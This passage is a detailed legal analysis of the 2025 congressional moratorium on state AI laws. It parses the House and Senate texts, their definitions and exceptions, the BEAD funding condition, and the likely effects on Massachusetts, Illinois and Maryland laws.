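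The moratorium was part of H.R. 1, a budget bill that Republicans were passing through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions out of such bills if they have little to do with the budget. Section 43201 gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI before setting out the moratorium, and Frazier and Thierer report that supporters cited this money as the connection to the budget. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators signed a joint letter opposing the moratorium. The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, and the Senate struck the moratorium about six weeks later.

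### What changed between the committee and the House floor

The first public text was the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), dated May 11. The version the House passed as part of H.R. 1 differed in several places.

| Clause | Committee text | Text the House passed |
|---|---|---|
| Operative verb | "regulating" | "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" |
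| Whose laws | "any law or regulation" | any law or regulation "of that State" or its subdivisions |
| Covered technology | AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems | The same three, if "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Definition of AI system | Lists "software" and "application" | Omits both words |
| Criminal penalties | No exception | An exception for provisions that carry them |

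A committee spokesperson attributed the changes to talks with consumer protection groups, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The spokesperson said the changes would help states enforce laws on child sexual abuse material and would preserve criminal penalties for abuses of AI.

Lawyers can argue that the two extra verbs narrowed the provision or that they changed nothing. Brody (2025), a civil rights and technology lawyer, takes the second view in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*. He reads "otherwise regulating" as a catchall for every form of regulation, which makes the first two verbs redundant. Since every law regulates something, he thinks the moratorium would cover a general law whenever a state applied it to a covered system.

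Courts often read a catchall at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Read that way, "otherwise regulating" means regulating in a way that resembles a limit or a restriction. This reading would help answer whether the moratorium would block state programs that only set up voluntary arrangements for AI, a question Frazier and Thierer left open. It would not settle whether a general ban on deception "restricts" AI. On that point the states would have had to rely on the presumption against preemption and on Justice Scalia's remark about "regulate" in *Morales*.

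Brody also reads "no State … may enforce" to cover lawsuits between private parties, because a state court uses the state's power when it applies state law. He cites *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional free speech protections to a private libel suit for that reason. He concludes that the moratorium could disturb ordinary software contracts. His point about private suits is persuasive, since the House listed "civil liability" among the requirements it had in mind. His conclusion about contracts is weaker, because holding a software company to terms it accepted is hard to describe as a state restriction on AI.

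The words "of that State" solved a smaller problem with the committee's wording, which a company could have cited against suits that state attorneys general bring under federal statutes such as the CAN-SPAM Act. An exception for federal requirements would probably have protected those suits anyway.

### Three overlapping definitions

The House took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 2020 statute at 15 U.S.C. 9401. It is unclear whether that definition's sentence about models sets conditions a system must meet. The House then defined three technologies.

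The moratorium defined an AI model as a "software component of an information system" that applies AI technology and turns defined inputs into outputs through "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". All software uses computational techniques, so this list excludes no software, and the definition is as broad as the borrowed definition of AI. It does not mention training, so a hand-written program could be an AI model if it counted as AI.

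The moratorium defined an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that uses AI "in whole or in part". The committee's longer list, which also included "software" and "application", had matched the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order almost word for word. Deleting those two words gave states a weak argument that Congress meant to exclude some ordinary programs, but most programs would still count as tools.

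The phrase "in whole or in part" makes an entire product covered technology even when only one component uses AI. A car with AI lane-keeping is an AI system, headlights included, so a state rule on headlights would apply to an AI system. Only the moratorium's operative verb or an exception could keep that rule outside the moratorium. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the moratorium. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a committee memo by her staff, emphasized this phrase and argued that states could no longer enforce their privacy laws against virtually any modern data collection, because some part of the system would use AI.

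The third definition, of an automated decision system, widened the moratorium the most, and Brody thinks it makes the other two mostly irrelevant. It covered a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process had to issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that output had to "materially influence or replace" human decision making.

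The provision's term "statistical modeling" covers a credit scorecard that a lender fits by logistic regression, so a court would not have to decide whether the scorecard infers anything or meets the 2020 definition of AI.

"Data analytics" is harder to apply, because the House did not define it. Brody takes it literally. A program analyzes an input to determine what output to give, so in his view nearly everything a computer does, apart from storing data, is data analytics. But the process also has to be "derived from" data analytics, and a court could take this to mean that someone worked out the process by analyzing data. That reading would exclude the bid spreadsheet, because an officer picked its weights, and the benefits rules engine, because its rules come from legislation. The dispute resembles the one over "infers" in the OECD's 2023 wording.

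"Simplified output" also has a broad and a narrow reading. Brody counts all computer output as simplified unless it is binary machine code, and he treats the score, classification and recommendation only as examples. A court that gave those examples more weight would require the output to condense information into something like a grade or a label. A résumé ranker's score qualifies under both readings, while a chatbot's three-page answer qualifies only under Brody's. The difference hardly matters for the chatbot, because it is an AI system in any case.

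"Materially influence" is a low threshold for the software's role in a decision. The House definition would almost certainly cover every tool regulated by New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, as well as tools the law doesn't cover because an interview counts for slightly more than the software's score. The moratorium applied to "political subdivisions" as well as states, so it could have blocked the city from enforcing any of Local Law 144.

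### The exceptions and the word "and"

The House drafted its exceptions as a "rule of construction" in two parts. The first part protected any state law or regulation that meets conditions on a list, here shortened:

1. Its primary purpose and effect is to ease the use of AI, either by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement.
2. It imposes no substantive requirement on the covered technology, for example on design, performance, documentation or civil liability. A requirement imposed under federal law is allowed. So is one under a generally applicable law, if the law imposes it "in the same manner" on other models and systems that provide "comparable functions".
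3. It imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs, and treats covered technology like other systems that perform comparable functions.

Brody argues that a law must satisfy all three conditions because the word "and" joins the second and third. On that reading, Massachusetts's Chapter 93A would fail because the legislature did not enact it to ease the use of AI. Nearly every other generally applicable law would fail for the same reason, so the second condition's language about general laws would protect almost nothing.

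A state law that only repealed a licensing rule for AI products would meet the first two conditions, because it would ease adoption without adding a requirement or a fee. But such a law would hardly need protection from a ban on laws that limit or restrict AI. Brody therefore goes only slightly too far in thinking it practically impossible for a law to meet both conditions.

Frazier and Thierer present the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which is enough, and Haykel does much the same. This is surely closer to what the drafters wanted, since they would have had no other reason to mention generally applicable laws, but the text does not quite allow it. As Brody points out, if "or" replaced "and", any law without a fee or bond aimed at technology would meet the third condition and be exempt, so the moratorium would block very few laws. The most sensible reading treats the first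 condition as one exception and the other two together as a second, but a court could adopt it only by rearranging the list.

The drafting history would not help that court. The committee's text listed removing legal obstacles and streamlining procedures as separate items, so a literal reader would have required a law to meet four conditions. The House version joined those two items with "or" and kept the "and" before the last item. A company could argue that the drafters used "or" when they meant "or", so the "and" they kept should be read literally.

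The second part of the rule protected any provision "to the extent that" a violation carries a criminal penalty. A state could still prosecute someone who spread an AI-generated sexual image of a real person. According to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, the victim could not rely on a state law that allows private lawsuits over such images, although Washington's version might count as technology-neutral and survive. The exception also gave states a reason to use criminal law more often. For example, a ban on employers concealing their use of AI would survive if violations were a misdemeanor, but not if they carried only a civil fine.

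### Whether any non-AI system has "comparable functions"

Even if courts had accepted the more generous reading of the list, general laws would still have had to pass the comparison in the second condition. The Senate Commerce Committee staff memo called this clause an "unsolvable paradox" that saved no state law. The staff argued that AI usually replaces a person, but the clause compares AI only with other "models and systems". They also argued that the definitions cover virtually all modern software, leaving none to compare AI with.

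A broader definition of covered technology extends the ban and also shrinks the exception for laws that impose the same duty on comparable systems outside the definition. Suppose a state requires every lender to tell rejected applicants the true reason. If the federal definition covers only trained models, the state can show that the exception applies by pointing to hand-weighted scorecards, which have to meet the same duty. If "data analytics" also covers the scorecards, the state has to point to a scoring system that does not run on a computer.

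Lenders can score applicants with a printed points table, and employers can sort them with a written test and a pass mark. Both are systems in the ordinary sense of the word, so "nothing" overstates the case. A speed limit applies in the same manner to automated cars and ordinary ones, which carry people along the same roads, although the staff warned that someone could set an automated car to drive 90 miles an hour through a school zone without breaking any enforceable law. Courts also try to avoid interpretations that leave a clause without effect. Brody, who is nearly as critical as the staff, accepts that a ban on racial discrimination by retailers might survive because it applies equally in a shop and online, but he doubts that laws against unfair rent-setting software would.

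The staff also claimed that the Supreme Court had made clear that "regulating" includes common-law and product liability claims. The nearest decision, *Riegel*, concerned the word "requirement". The difference matters less here because the House named civil liability as one kind of requirement.

Lawyers who expected general laws to survive relied mainly on Congress's intent. In *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, a note for the law firm Kelley Drye, Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025) wrote that the provision did not appear intended to affect neutral laws such as those on unfair and deceptive practices. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that states could still use consumer protection laws against fraud if those laws did not target AI specifically. Frazier and Thierer agree, and add that the moratorium would not stop courts from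 hearing claims under existing consumer protection statutes.

Statements of purpose would have helped states in court, but they would not have shown a judge which non-AI system to use for the comparison. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, considered it reasonable to read one of the exceptions as protecting state privacy laws, but warned in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that states could not count on courts to agree. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that the provision endangered "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", as Gorecki and colleagues report.

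Even a careful drafter could easily have written a law that the moratorium covered. Frazier and Thierer suggest that a state worried about AI bias in lending should avoid a law on AI and instead strengthen its discrimination rules "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium named automated decision systems as well as AI, so the rewritten law would still single out a covered technology. To be safe, a state would have had to write a rule about all lending decisions, including those that people make unaided.

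Brody expected that courts would need at least five to ten years to settle the provision's scope. The moratorium itself would have lasted ten.

### How one analyst rated sixteen state laws

In a June 6, 2025 paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel tested the wording on sixteen enacted laws and rated the risk that the moratorium would void each one. His ratings also cover the Senate's version, which kept most of the House wording but tied the moratorium to broadband money.

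| Rating | State laws | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Illinois's AI amendment to its Human Rights Act and its law on AI in video interviews; Colorado's 2024 AI Act; Utah's AI Policy Act; California's laws on labeling AI content and disclosing training data | They put disclosure duties, limits on use or liability on AI |
| Possible | Texas's privacy act; Maine's limits on facial surveillance by officials; child safety laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah; Wisconsin's rule on synthetic media in political advertising; Virginia's law on synthetic content; Tennessee's ELVIS Act | The definitions may cover the software, but a court could find the law general or aimed at something else |
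| Unlikely | California's and New Hampshire's laws on state agencies' own use of AI | They do not appear to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce |

All six laws in the "likely" group make AI their subject. The eight "possible" ones mostly concern feeds, profiling, facial recognition or synthetic media, and for these the exact federal wording matters most. For example, Haykel doubts that anyone meant the moratorium to reach New York's law on addictive feeds, but he thinks the definitions plausibly cover an algorithm that chooses what a child sees next. Wisconsin has a different defense. Its rule requires a disclosure in political advertisements, so a court might say that the state regulates what AI produces and not the AI itself.

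Commentators disagree about whether the moratorium would block the profiling opt-out in the Texas privacy act. Frazier and Thierer expect comprehensive privacy laws to remain generally enforceable. Cantwell's summary says the moratorium would block the opt-out but not the rest of such a law, and it lists seventeen states with similar rights. Haykel considers Texas a gray area. He thinks a court might limit the moratorium to laws whose title or main focus is AI, but he finds that reading hard to reconcile with the text. The outcome may again depend on the phrase "data analytics." If it covers all automated profiling, the opt-out applies only to covered technology, and Texas has no other software to offer as a comparison.

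In discussing Tennessee's ELVIS Act, Haykel asks how much of a statute a court would examine. The Act added protection against voice copying to an existing law on the commercial use of a person's identity. A court might find a rule about AI if it looked only at the addition, but a general property right, extended to close a gap, if it looked at the whole law. The House wording is inconsistent on this point. It barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation", but its criminal exception applied to "any provision of a law". A company could argue from this difference that the ban applies to whole laws. Neither side of the public debate wanted that result, and Cantwell, Frazier and Thierer all assumed that a court would remove only the offending provision.

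### Why procurement laws divided readers

Haykel and Cantwell both criticized the moratorium but disagreed about whether it would preempt a 2024 New Hampshire law that forbids state agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public. Haykel rated the law unlikely to be affected. Cantwell's summary listed it among the laws the moratorium would preempt, along with Maryland's AI Governance Act and a New York law that requires agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

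Haykel and Cantwell disagree about how to read the phrase "entered into interstate commerce". Haykel asked whether the state law regulates AI in connection with interstate commerce, which a law that only instructs a state's own agencies does not seem to do. Cantwell asked where the technology came from, so on her reading a state could still enforce rules about AI it develops itself, but not rules about how it buys and uses commercially available products.

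The grammar supports Cantwell's reading, because the phrase describes the AI models and systems, not the state law. If New Hampshire's police buy a facial recognition product from a company in another state, the product has entered interstate commerce, whoever uses it. Brody adds that the Supreme Court interprets interstate commerce broadly enough to include local activity with a substantial effect on the national market, so the phrase would exclude very little. The exceptions also support this reading, because the House protected laws that streamline procurement in order to ease the adoption of AI, and it would not have needed to if the moratorium did not cover procurement laws.

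Haykel's rating of one law, Maine's, comes close to Cantwell's reading. Maine bars officials from using facial surveillance systems and from making agreements with outside companies for that purpose. Haykel rated the law "possible" rather than "unlikely" because a ban on outside agreements might regulate AI in interstate commerce. Maryland's main prohibition concerns procurement, so it resembles Maine's ban on agreements more than New Hampshire's rules on use. Haykel did not rate the Maryland law, but his reasoning suggests a rating of at least "possible".

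States had a better defense in the moratorium's verbs. It is not obvious that a state "limits" or "restricts" a technology by telling its own staff which products to buy, when everyone else may still buy it. The moratorium's practical effect on such laws would also have been smaller than it first appears. Even if Maryland could not have enforced its Act, its agencies could still have refused to buy systems they distrusted. The legislature would have lost the power to make an agency follow the Act's rules when the agency wanted to ignore them.

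### The three test laws under the House text

H.R. 1 became law on July 4, 2025, as Hung notes. If it had still contained the moratorium, the ten years would have started three days after Maryland's limits on AI procurement took effect and six days before Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest. Illinois would have been unable to enforce its AI subsection when it took effect about six months later.

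In the Massachusetts case, the definitions would not have covered the underwriters' own decisions. They probably would not have covered the knockout rule either, because it was a policy choice, not the result of data analysis. Earnest's early scorecard is harder to classify. Its weights were hand-picked, which favors Massachusetts on the stricter reading of "derived from", but Earnest could have argued that the scorecard was a product of data analytics because it used colleges' default rates.

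If the moratorium had covered the scorecard, Massachusetts would have argued that Chapter 93A does not "regulate" software and, in any case, treats a printed scoring table the same way. The exception for federal requirements would have helped the state with its claims based on federal lending law. Earnest's strongest argument would have concerned the settlement terms. The duties to test models and inventory training data look very much like the "performance" and "documentation" requirements that the House listed, and human underwriters have no training data to inventory. Earnest agreed to those terms, but the next lender might have cited the moratorium and refused them.

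The moratorium would have affected parts of the Illinois Human Rights Act differently. The Act's duty to notify employees about AI has no counterpart for other systems, so none of the moratorium's exceptions would have applied. The ban on AI use that results in discrimination is also specific to AI, and Haykel rated the amendment containing both provisions "likely" to be void. The older general ban on discrimination would probably have survived, because employers have long screened applicants with written tests, and the Act applies to those tests in the same way as to AI.

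The table gives the result for each part of the three laws under both readings of the list of exceptions.

| State law or duty | If each exception stands alone | If a law must meet every condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 93A, used against unfair lending software | Probably enforceable: paper scoring is a comparable system | Depends on whether a general law "regulates" software |
| Settlement terms on testing and documenting models | Disputed: the statute is general, but the duties fall on models | In greater doubt: only the verb protects the state |
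| Illinois's general ban on job discrimination, used against a résumé ranker | Probably enforceable: written tests face the same rule | Depends on whether a general law "regulates" software |
| Illinois's AI notice duty | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |
| Illinois's ban on AI use that results in discrimination | Very likely not enforceable | Very likely not enforceable |
| Maryland's conditions on buying commercial AI | Disputed: Cantwell lists them as preempted | Disputed, for the same reason |
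| Maryland's rules for AI that agencies build themselves | Probably enforceable: the AI has not entered interstate commerce | Probably enforceable, for the same reason |

### The same words in a later bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, revived the House wording on September 16, 2025, in H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill copied the three definitions, the operative verbs and the exceptions, and shortened the moratorium to five years. Its findings state that no universal legal definition of AI exists and that a preemption law should define its scope precisely. But the bill left "data analytics", "simplified output" and "comparable functions" undefined, and it kept the "and" that Brody had criticized almost four months earlier.

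Baumgartner's bill added a clause that let states set performance, security and other requirements for AI systems they buy or use, as long as these do not work as "de facto regulations of private parties" beyond the state's role as a customer. The clause would protect Maryland's inventories and impact assessments, and probably its demand that a vendor document the product it sells to the state. Maryland would lose this protection if it required vendors to apply its standards to products they sell to everyone else.

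The procurement exception in the September bill mentions only AI systems, while the ban also covers automated decision systems. A state's purchasing rules for a statistical scoring tool that is not AI under the 2020 definition might therefore be unprotected, which is odd because the tool is the simpler technology. Companies could also have argued that the House text must already have covered procurement, since otherwise nobody would have added an exception for it. States could answer that one member's bill in September is poor evidence of what the House meant in May.

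*Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, described a moratorium on "new" state and local mandates that preserved "basic consumer protection laws". But the bill's text also bars the enforcement of existing laws, and it never mentions consumer protection, so whether those laws remain enforceable would again depend on the comparison with non-AI systems. The House referred the bill to the Science Committee and eleven others, and on December 19, 2025, it went to a subcommittee on oversight and investigations, according to Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025).

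## The Senate version that tied the moratorium to broadband money

The House moratorium was vulnerable to challenge under the Byrd rule because a ban on enforcing state laws spends no federal money. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, turned the ban into a condition on grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created BEAD in late 2021, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025) describes it as a program of grants to 56 states and territories. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, distributes the program's $42.45 billion.

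The committee kept the House's operative verbs and its three overlapping definitions, and any change it made to their scope broadened it. Its definition of an AI system restored "software" and "application", which the House had deleted. Haykel points out that its exceptions also omitted the House's protection for criminal provisions. A state that took the money could therefore have put its grant at risk by prosecuting someone under a criminal law aimed at AI-generated images.

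### How the ban became a condition

The first Senate draft, released on June 5, offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through the BEAD broadband program. According to Roll Call (2025), a state could receive a share only if it paused its regulation of AI. *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, notes that the draft's ban was separate from its funding clause and concludes that the ban bound every state, including those that refused broadband money.

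On June 25 the committee released a new draft, which called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on the Byrd rule, had approved this version. A day later she reportedly told Cruz that it might break the rules (Center for American Progress, 2025, *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*). The committee rewrote the funding clauses on June 27, and the parliamentarian cleared them again.

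Senators Cruz and Blackburn negotiated the last version on June 29. Its full text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, shows how the finished mechanism would have worked:

1. **Condition.** Commerce could not commit any of the new $500 million to a state that was out of compliance with the pause.
2. **Pause.** For five years after enactment, a state that took any of that money could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" the covered technology. The earlier drafts had set ten years.
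3. **Certification.** The state had to certify its compliance in its initial, semiannual and final reports on its BEAD grant.
4. **Recovery.** If a state took new money and broke the pause, Commerce could "deobligate grant funds awarded" to it, which means canceling the government's commitment to pay.

The state also had to certify how its grant recipients bought AI infrastructure. They could use bulk contracts that NTIA would negotiate with $25 million of the new money, or show that their own contracts were at least as cost-effective.

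The Senate certification would have required a state official to take a position twice a year on every law the moratorium might cover, without a list of covered laws and with "data analytics" still undefined. Under the House ban, a state attorney general could have enforced such a law in good faith and waited for a company to object.

### How one doubtful law could cost a whole grant

Under an ordinary preemption provision, a state that misjudges a definition loses a case. Under the Senate text, a state that had taken the new money could also have lost its grant. A slightly overbroad definition therefore does much more harm when money depends on it, because the penalty does not depend on the importance of the law that triggered it.

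North Carolina has regulated automatic dialing machines since 2003. *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a release from Senator Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, argues that these machines fall within the bill's broad definition of AI. It adds that state robocall laws are not generally applicable, since they treat a telemarketer who uses a machine differently from one who hires people to dial.

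The argument about the definition is doubtful. A machine that works through a list of numbers makes no predictions and scores no one, and in *Facebook v. Duguid* the Supreme Court refused to read a definition broadly enough to cover ordinary phones. North Carolina would probably win in court. But if it had taken the new money, it would have to consider how much it could lose by being wrong before suing a robocaller, and the safest choice would be not to sue. The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, wrote that the state could not enforce a law that even arguably broke the pause without risking all its broadband money.

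Some supporters of the provision wanted this caution. The law firm Mintz (2025) quoted an AI company that favored Cruz's approach because states would be more careful about "imposing costly AI mandates when they stand to lose federal grants". The company was referring to poorly designed state AI laws, but the same pressure would apply to a robocall law, because a state's lawyers would consider the risk to the grant rather than which laws the senators disliked.

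Cruz's home state, Texas, faced the problem too. Governor Greg Abbott had just signed the state's AI act when The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the act would likely jeopardize Texas's share of the new money.

It is unclear whether a city could have caused a state to lose its grant. The pause bound any state, "or political subdivision thereof", to which Commerce had committed new funds. If New York State took the money and New York City kept enforcing its hiring law, the state could argue that the city had received no funds and so was not bound. A company could answer that the funding condition applies to the state, and that its cities are bound along with it. Even then, it would be unclear whether the city's enforcement put the state out of compliance under the recovery clause.

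Companies might not have had to wait for Commerce to act. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for LawAI, point out that the pause flatly provided that no state taking the money "may enforce" the covered laws, and did not make action by Commerce the only remedy. In *Morales*, airlines obtained an injunction under similar wording. Bullock and Arnold think companies could probably have done the same against a participating state, or raised the pause as a defense when a state sued them.

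If they are right, a state that accepted the money would have faced both everything in the House ban and the loss of its grant. Their later memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), argues that this also violated the Byrd rule. A promise to the government can be a term of a grant, but a right for outsiders to sue is not a grant term. Adding a sentence that made loss of the new money the only penalty would have solved the problem.

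### How much money was at stake

Cruz always described the pause as voluntary. His one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, applied the conditions to states "if - and only if" they chose to take some of the $500 million. In *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), Broadband Breakfast reported that it had asked his office about the older money. The office replied that the Commerce Department had already committed all of it and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the provision applied only to the new $500 million.

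Cantwell argued that the June 25 draft put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. The draft barred Commerce from committing any amounts "made available to carry out this section", and "this section" was the entire BEAD statute. Commerce had already committed the money to the states, as Cruz's office said, but the draft also covered money for "any other subgrantee", meaning the internet companies that would build the networks, and the states had not yet committed anything to them. The Center for American Progress adds that no state had received its full award, because NTIA still had to approve each state's final plan.

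Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* uses Utah as its example. The state had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring certain businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have had to certify that it complied with the pause even if it wanted none of the new money, and it could not have paid anyone to build a network until it did. NTIA could also have canceled the $317 million and offered it again with the pause attached, or given it to states that had agreed to the pause.

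The memo does not estimate Utah's share of the new money. If Commerce had divided the $475 million left after the contract set-aside in the same proportions as the original program, Utah would have received

475 × (317 ÷ 42,450) ≈ $3.5 million

The table shows how much Utah would have put at risk if it kept enforcing its disclosure law.

| Utah's choice | Cruz: only the new money | Bullock and Arnold: all BEAD money, once a state takes any new money | Cantwell, on the June 25 draft: all BEAD money in every case |
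|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the new money | Nothing | Nothing, unless Commerce cancels the old grant for another reason and offers it again | $317 million |
| Takes the new money | About $3.5 million | About $320.5 million | About $320.5 million |

The size of the risk also determines how sure a state must be before it enforces a law. Let E be the amount that Commerce could take back, and p the chance that it would treat a lawsuit as a violation and act on it. The expected loss is then

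p × E

Suppose Utah could win a settlement of $2.5 million, the amount that Earnest paid Massachusetts. If only the new money is at risk, the expected loss exceeds the settlement when p is above roughly 70%. If the full allocation is at risk, p needs to be above only 0.8%. This comparison leaves out much of what matters to a state, because an attorney general rarely sues for the money alone.

Cantwell had the stronger argument about the June 25 draft, and the committee rewrote it two days later, which suggests that her objection had some force. The final text tied the condition, the pause and the certification to the new appropriation, so a state that refused the money would have had no obligations under those clauses. The Center for American Progress wrote that the rewrite dealt with nearly every funding problem it had raised. It remained concerned that the phrase introducing the new money,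 "In addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated to the Program", might still make those clauses apply to the old money. That reading is strained, since the phrase most naturally means that the two sums are separate.

Bullock and Arnold's objection is stronger because it concerns the recovery clause, which even in the final version let Commerce cancel "grant funds awarded", not only new funds. They once called this meaning clear and unambiguous, though their memo on the Byrd rule called it the most likely reading. By June 30 the two sides' positions on this point were close. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that Cruz's office maintained that states could lose BEAD money only if they had taken the extra funds. That answers the fear that states would be forced into the moratorium, but it does little to reassure a state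 tempted by $3.5 million.

Cantwell then argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to accept the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did. The amendment did not require this, but he had considerable latitude to try. Tech Policy Press noted that NTIA imposes new terms when it approves plans, and that its June 9 guidance had already changed the program after the states signed their agreements. Lutnick had also written that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which it could do only if every state accepted the money.

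### The exceptions that Blackburn negotiated

Blackburn had opposed the moratorium largely because of Tennessee's ELVIS Act and child safety laws. In the agreement announced on June 29, she obtained a five-year term for the moratorium and a list of named laws. She said the new text would "exempt state laws that protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to Axios (2025).

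The list covered laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as bodies of common law such as negligence. The compromise introduced these with "such as", making them examples of a "generally applicable law or regulation" rather than separate exceptions. It protected a law only if the law could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably carrying out its broader purposes.

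The new drafting was clearly better than the House's in one respect. Brody had argued that the House's exceptions, joined by "and", protected a general law only if it was also meant to promote AI. The compromise let a law qualify either by promoting AI or by being generally applicable, as long as it met the limits on fees and bonds. Except in the clause on fees, it also dropped the House's requirement that a general law treat AI the same way as other systems with "comparable functions", so states would no longer have had to find a non-AI product that resembled a chatbot.

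### What "undue or disproportionate burden" could undo

The compromise replaced the comparison with a test that is at least as hard to apply. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a second commentary that LawAI published the same evening, concludes that the ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to save, would probably fail that test. The act applies to any technology, but nearly all of its burden would fall on companies that make or use AI, and a burden that falls mainly on AI looks disproportionate. On this reading, the act was one of the laws most likely to lose its protection.

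The argument depends on the burden phrase applying to every item on the list, including likeness laws. Blackburn could have answered that it limited only the last item, "a body of common law". Arnold and Bullock point to the comma between that item and the phrase, which suggests that the phrase modifies the whole list. The Supreme Court gave similar weight to a comma in *Duguid*. They also argue that common law is general by nature, so a limit on disproportionate burdens would have little effect on it but a substantial effect on statutes on voices and images.

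A state could reasonably have replied that "disproportionate" was unclear, because the text did not specify what the burden had to be proportionate to. If a judge compared AI companies with the makers of tape recorders, the ELVIS Act would fail. If the judge compared the burden on AI companies with the share of voice copying that AI makes possible, the act might pass, because the companies that bear most of the burden also provide most of the tools for copying voices. The reference to a law's "broader underlying purposes" gives this second comparison some support. But "undue" and "disproportionate" were separate tests, so a law that passed one could still fail the other.

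The named exception for children's online safety was even weaker. Senate Commerce Committee Democrats listed a New York proposal that would make chatbot companies provide suicide hotline details when a conversation turned to self-harm. That proposal concerns children's safety but applies only to chatbots, so it might not count as generally applicable. Cantwell's staff also argued that any law on harmful social media feeds regulates the automated decision systems behind them. A platform could argue that such a law burdens only its ranking software.

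Arnold and Bullock thought the phrase might also remove protection from older laws on facial recognition and personal data. If so, the new test would have narrowed the June draft's exemption for general laws while appearing to add to it.

Opponents went further. A coalition of more than 130 groups, whose letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, wrote that states would have to prove that their laws imposed no such burden. The provision did not assign the burden of proof, and a court might have placed it on the company claiming the pause's protection. But a state that certified its compliance for the grant would have been vouching for each of its laws, wherever a court might later place the burden of proof.

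Defenders thought the critics saw a loophole that did not exist. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the named laws as a clarification, since general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and product recalls had always been exempt. It saw a greater risk that states would "contort" the exception to pass AI regulation under another name. A limit on burdens would help prevent that. Without one, a state could write a licensing rule for any "system that generates text in response to a question" and call it general because it never mentioned AI.

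The worry is fair, but the phrase could not easily both prevent evasion and protect the ELVIS Act. Like the licensing rule, Tennessee's act avoids naming AI and burdens mostly AI companies, so a judge would find it hard to block the rule and spare the act. Congress could have avoided the difficulty by exempting likeness laws outright and applying the burden test only to general laws it had not named.

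Groups outside the Senate were similarly divided. IAPP reported that TechNet, a technology trade association, welcomed the revision, while the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected the idea of a burden on AI to lead to a lot of litigation.

### The three test laws under the Senate texts

Neither Senate text would have directly affected any of the three laws if the state that passed it had refused the money, at least after the committee rewrote the funding clauses. Massachusetts, Illinois and Maryland could each have weighed a small grant against the laws they would have to stop enforcing. The table assumes that each state took the new money. The June column refers to the text before the compromise. According to Arnold and Bullock, that text exempted generally applicable laws without the burden test.

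| State law or duty | June text | Compromise of June 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 93A, used against unfair lending software | Probably enforceable, as a general law | Probably enforceable: the text names this kind of law, subject to the burden test |
| Settlement terms on testing and documenting models | Disputed: the statute is general, but the duties fall on models | In greater doubt: the duties fall only on software |
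| Illinois's general ban on job discrimination, used against a résumé ranker | Probably enforceable, as a general law | Probably enforceable, though the text does not name civil rights laws |
| Illinois's AI notice duty | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |
| Illinois's ban on AI use that results in discrimination | Very likely not enforceable | Very likely not enforceable |
| Maryland's conditions on buying commercial AI | Disputed, as under the House text | Disputed: no named exception fits |

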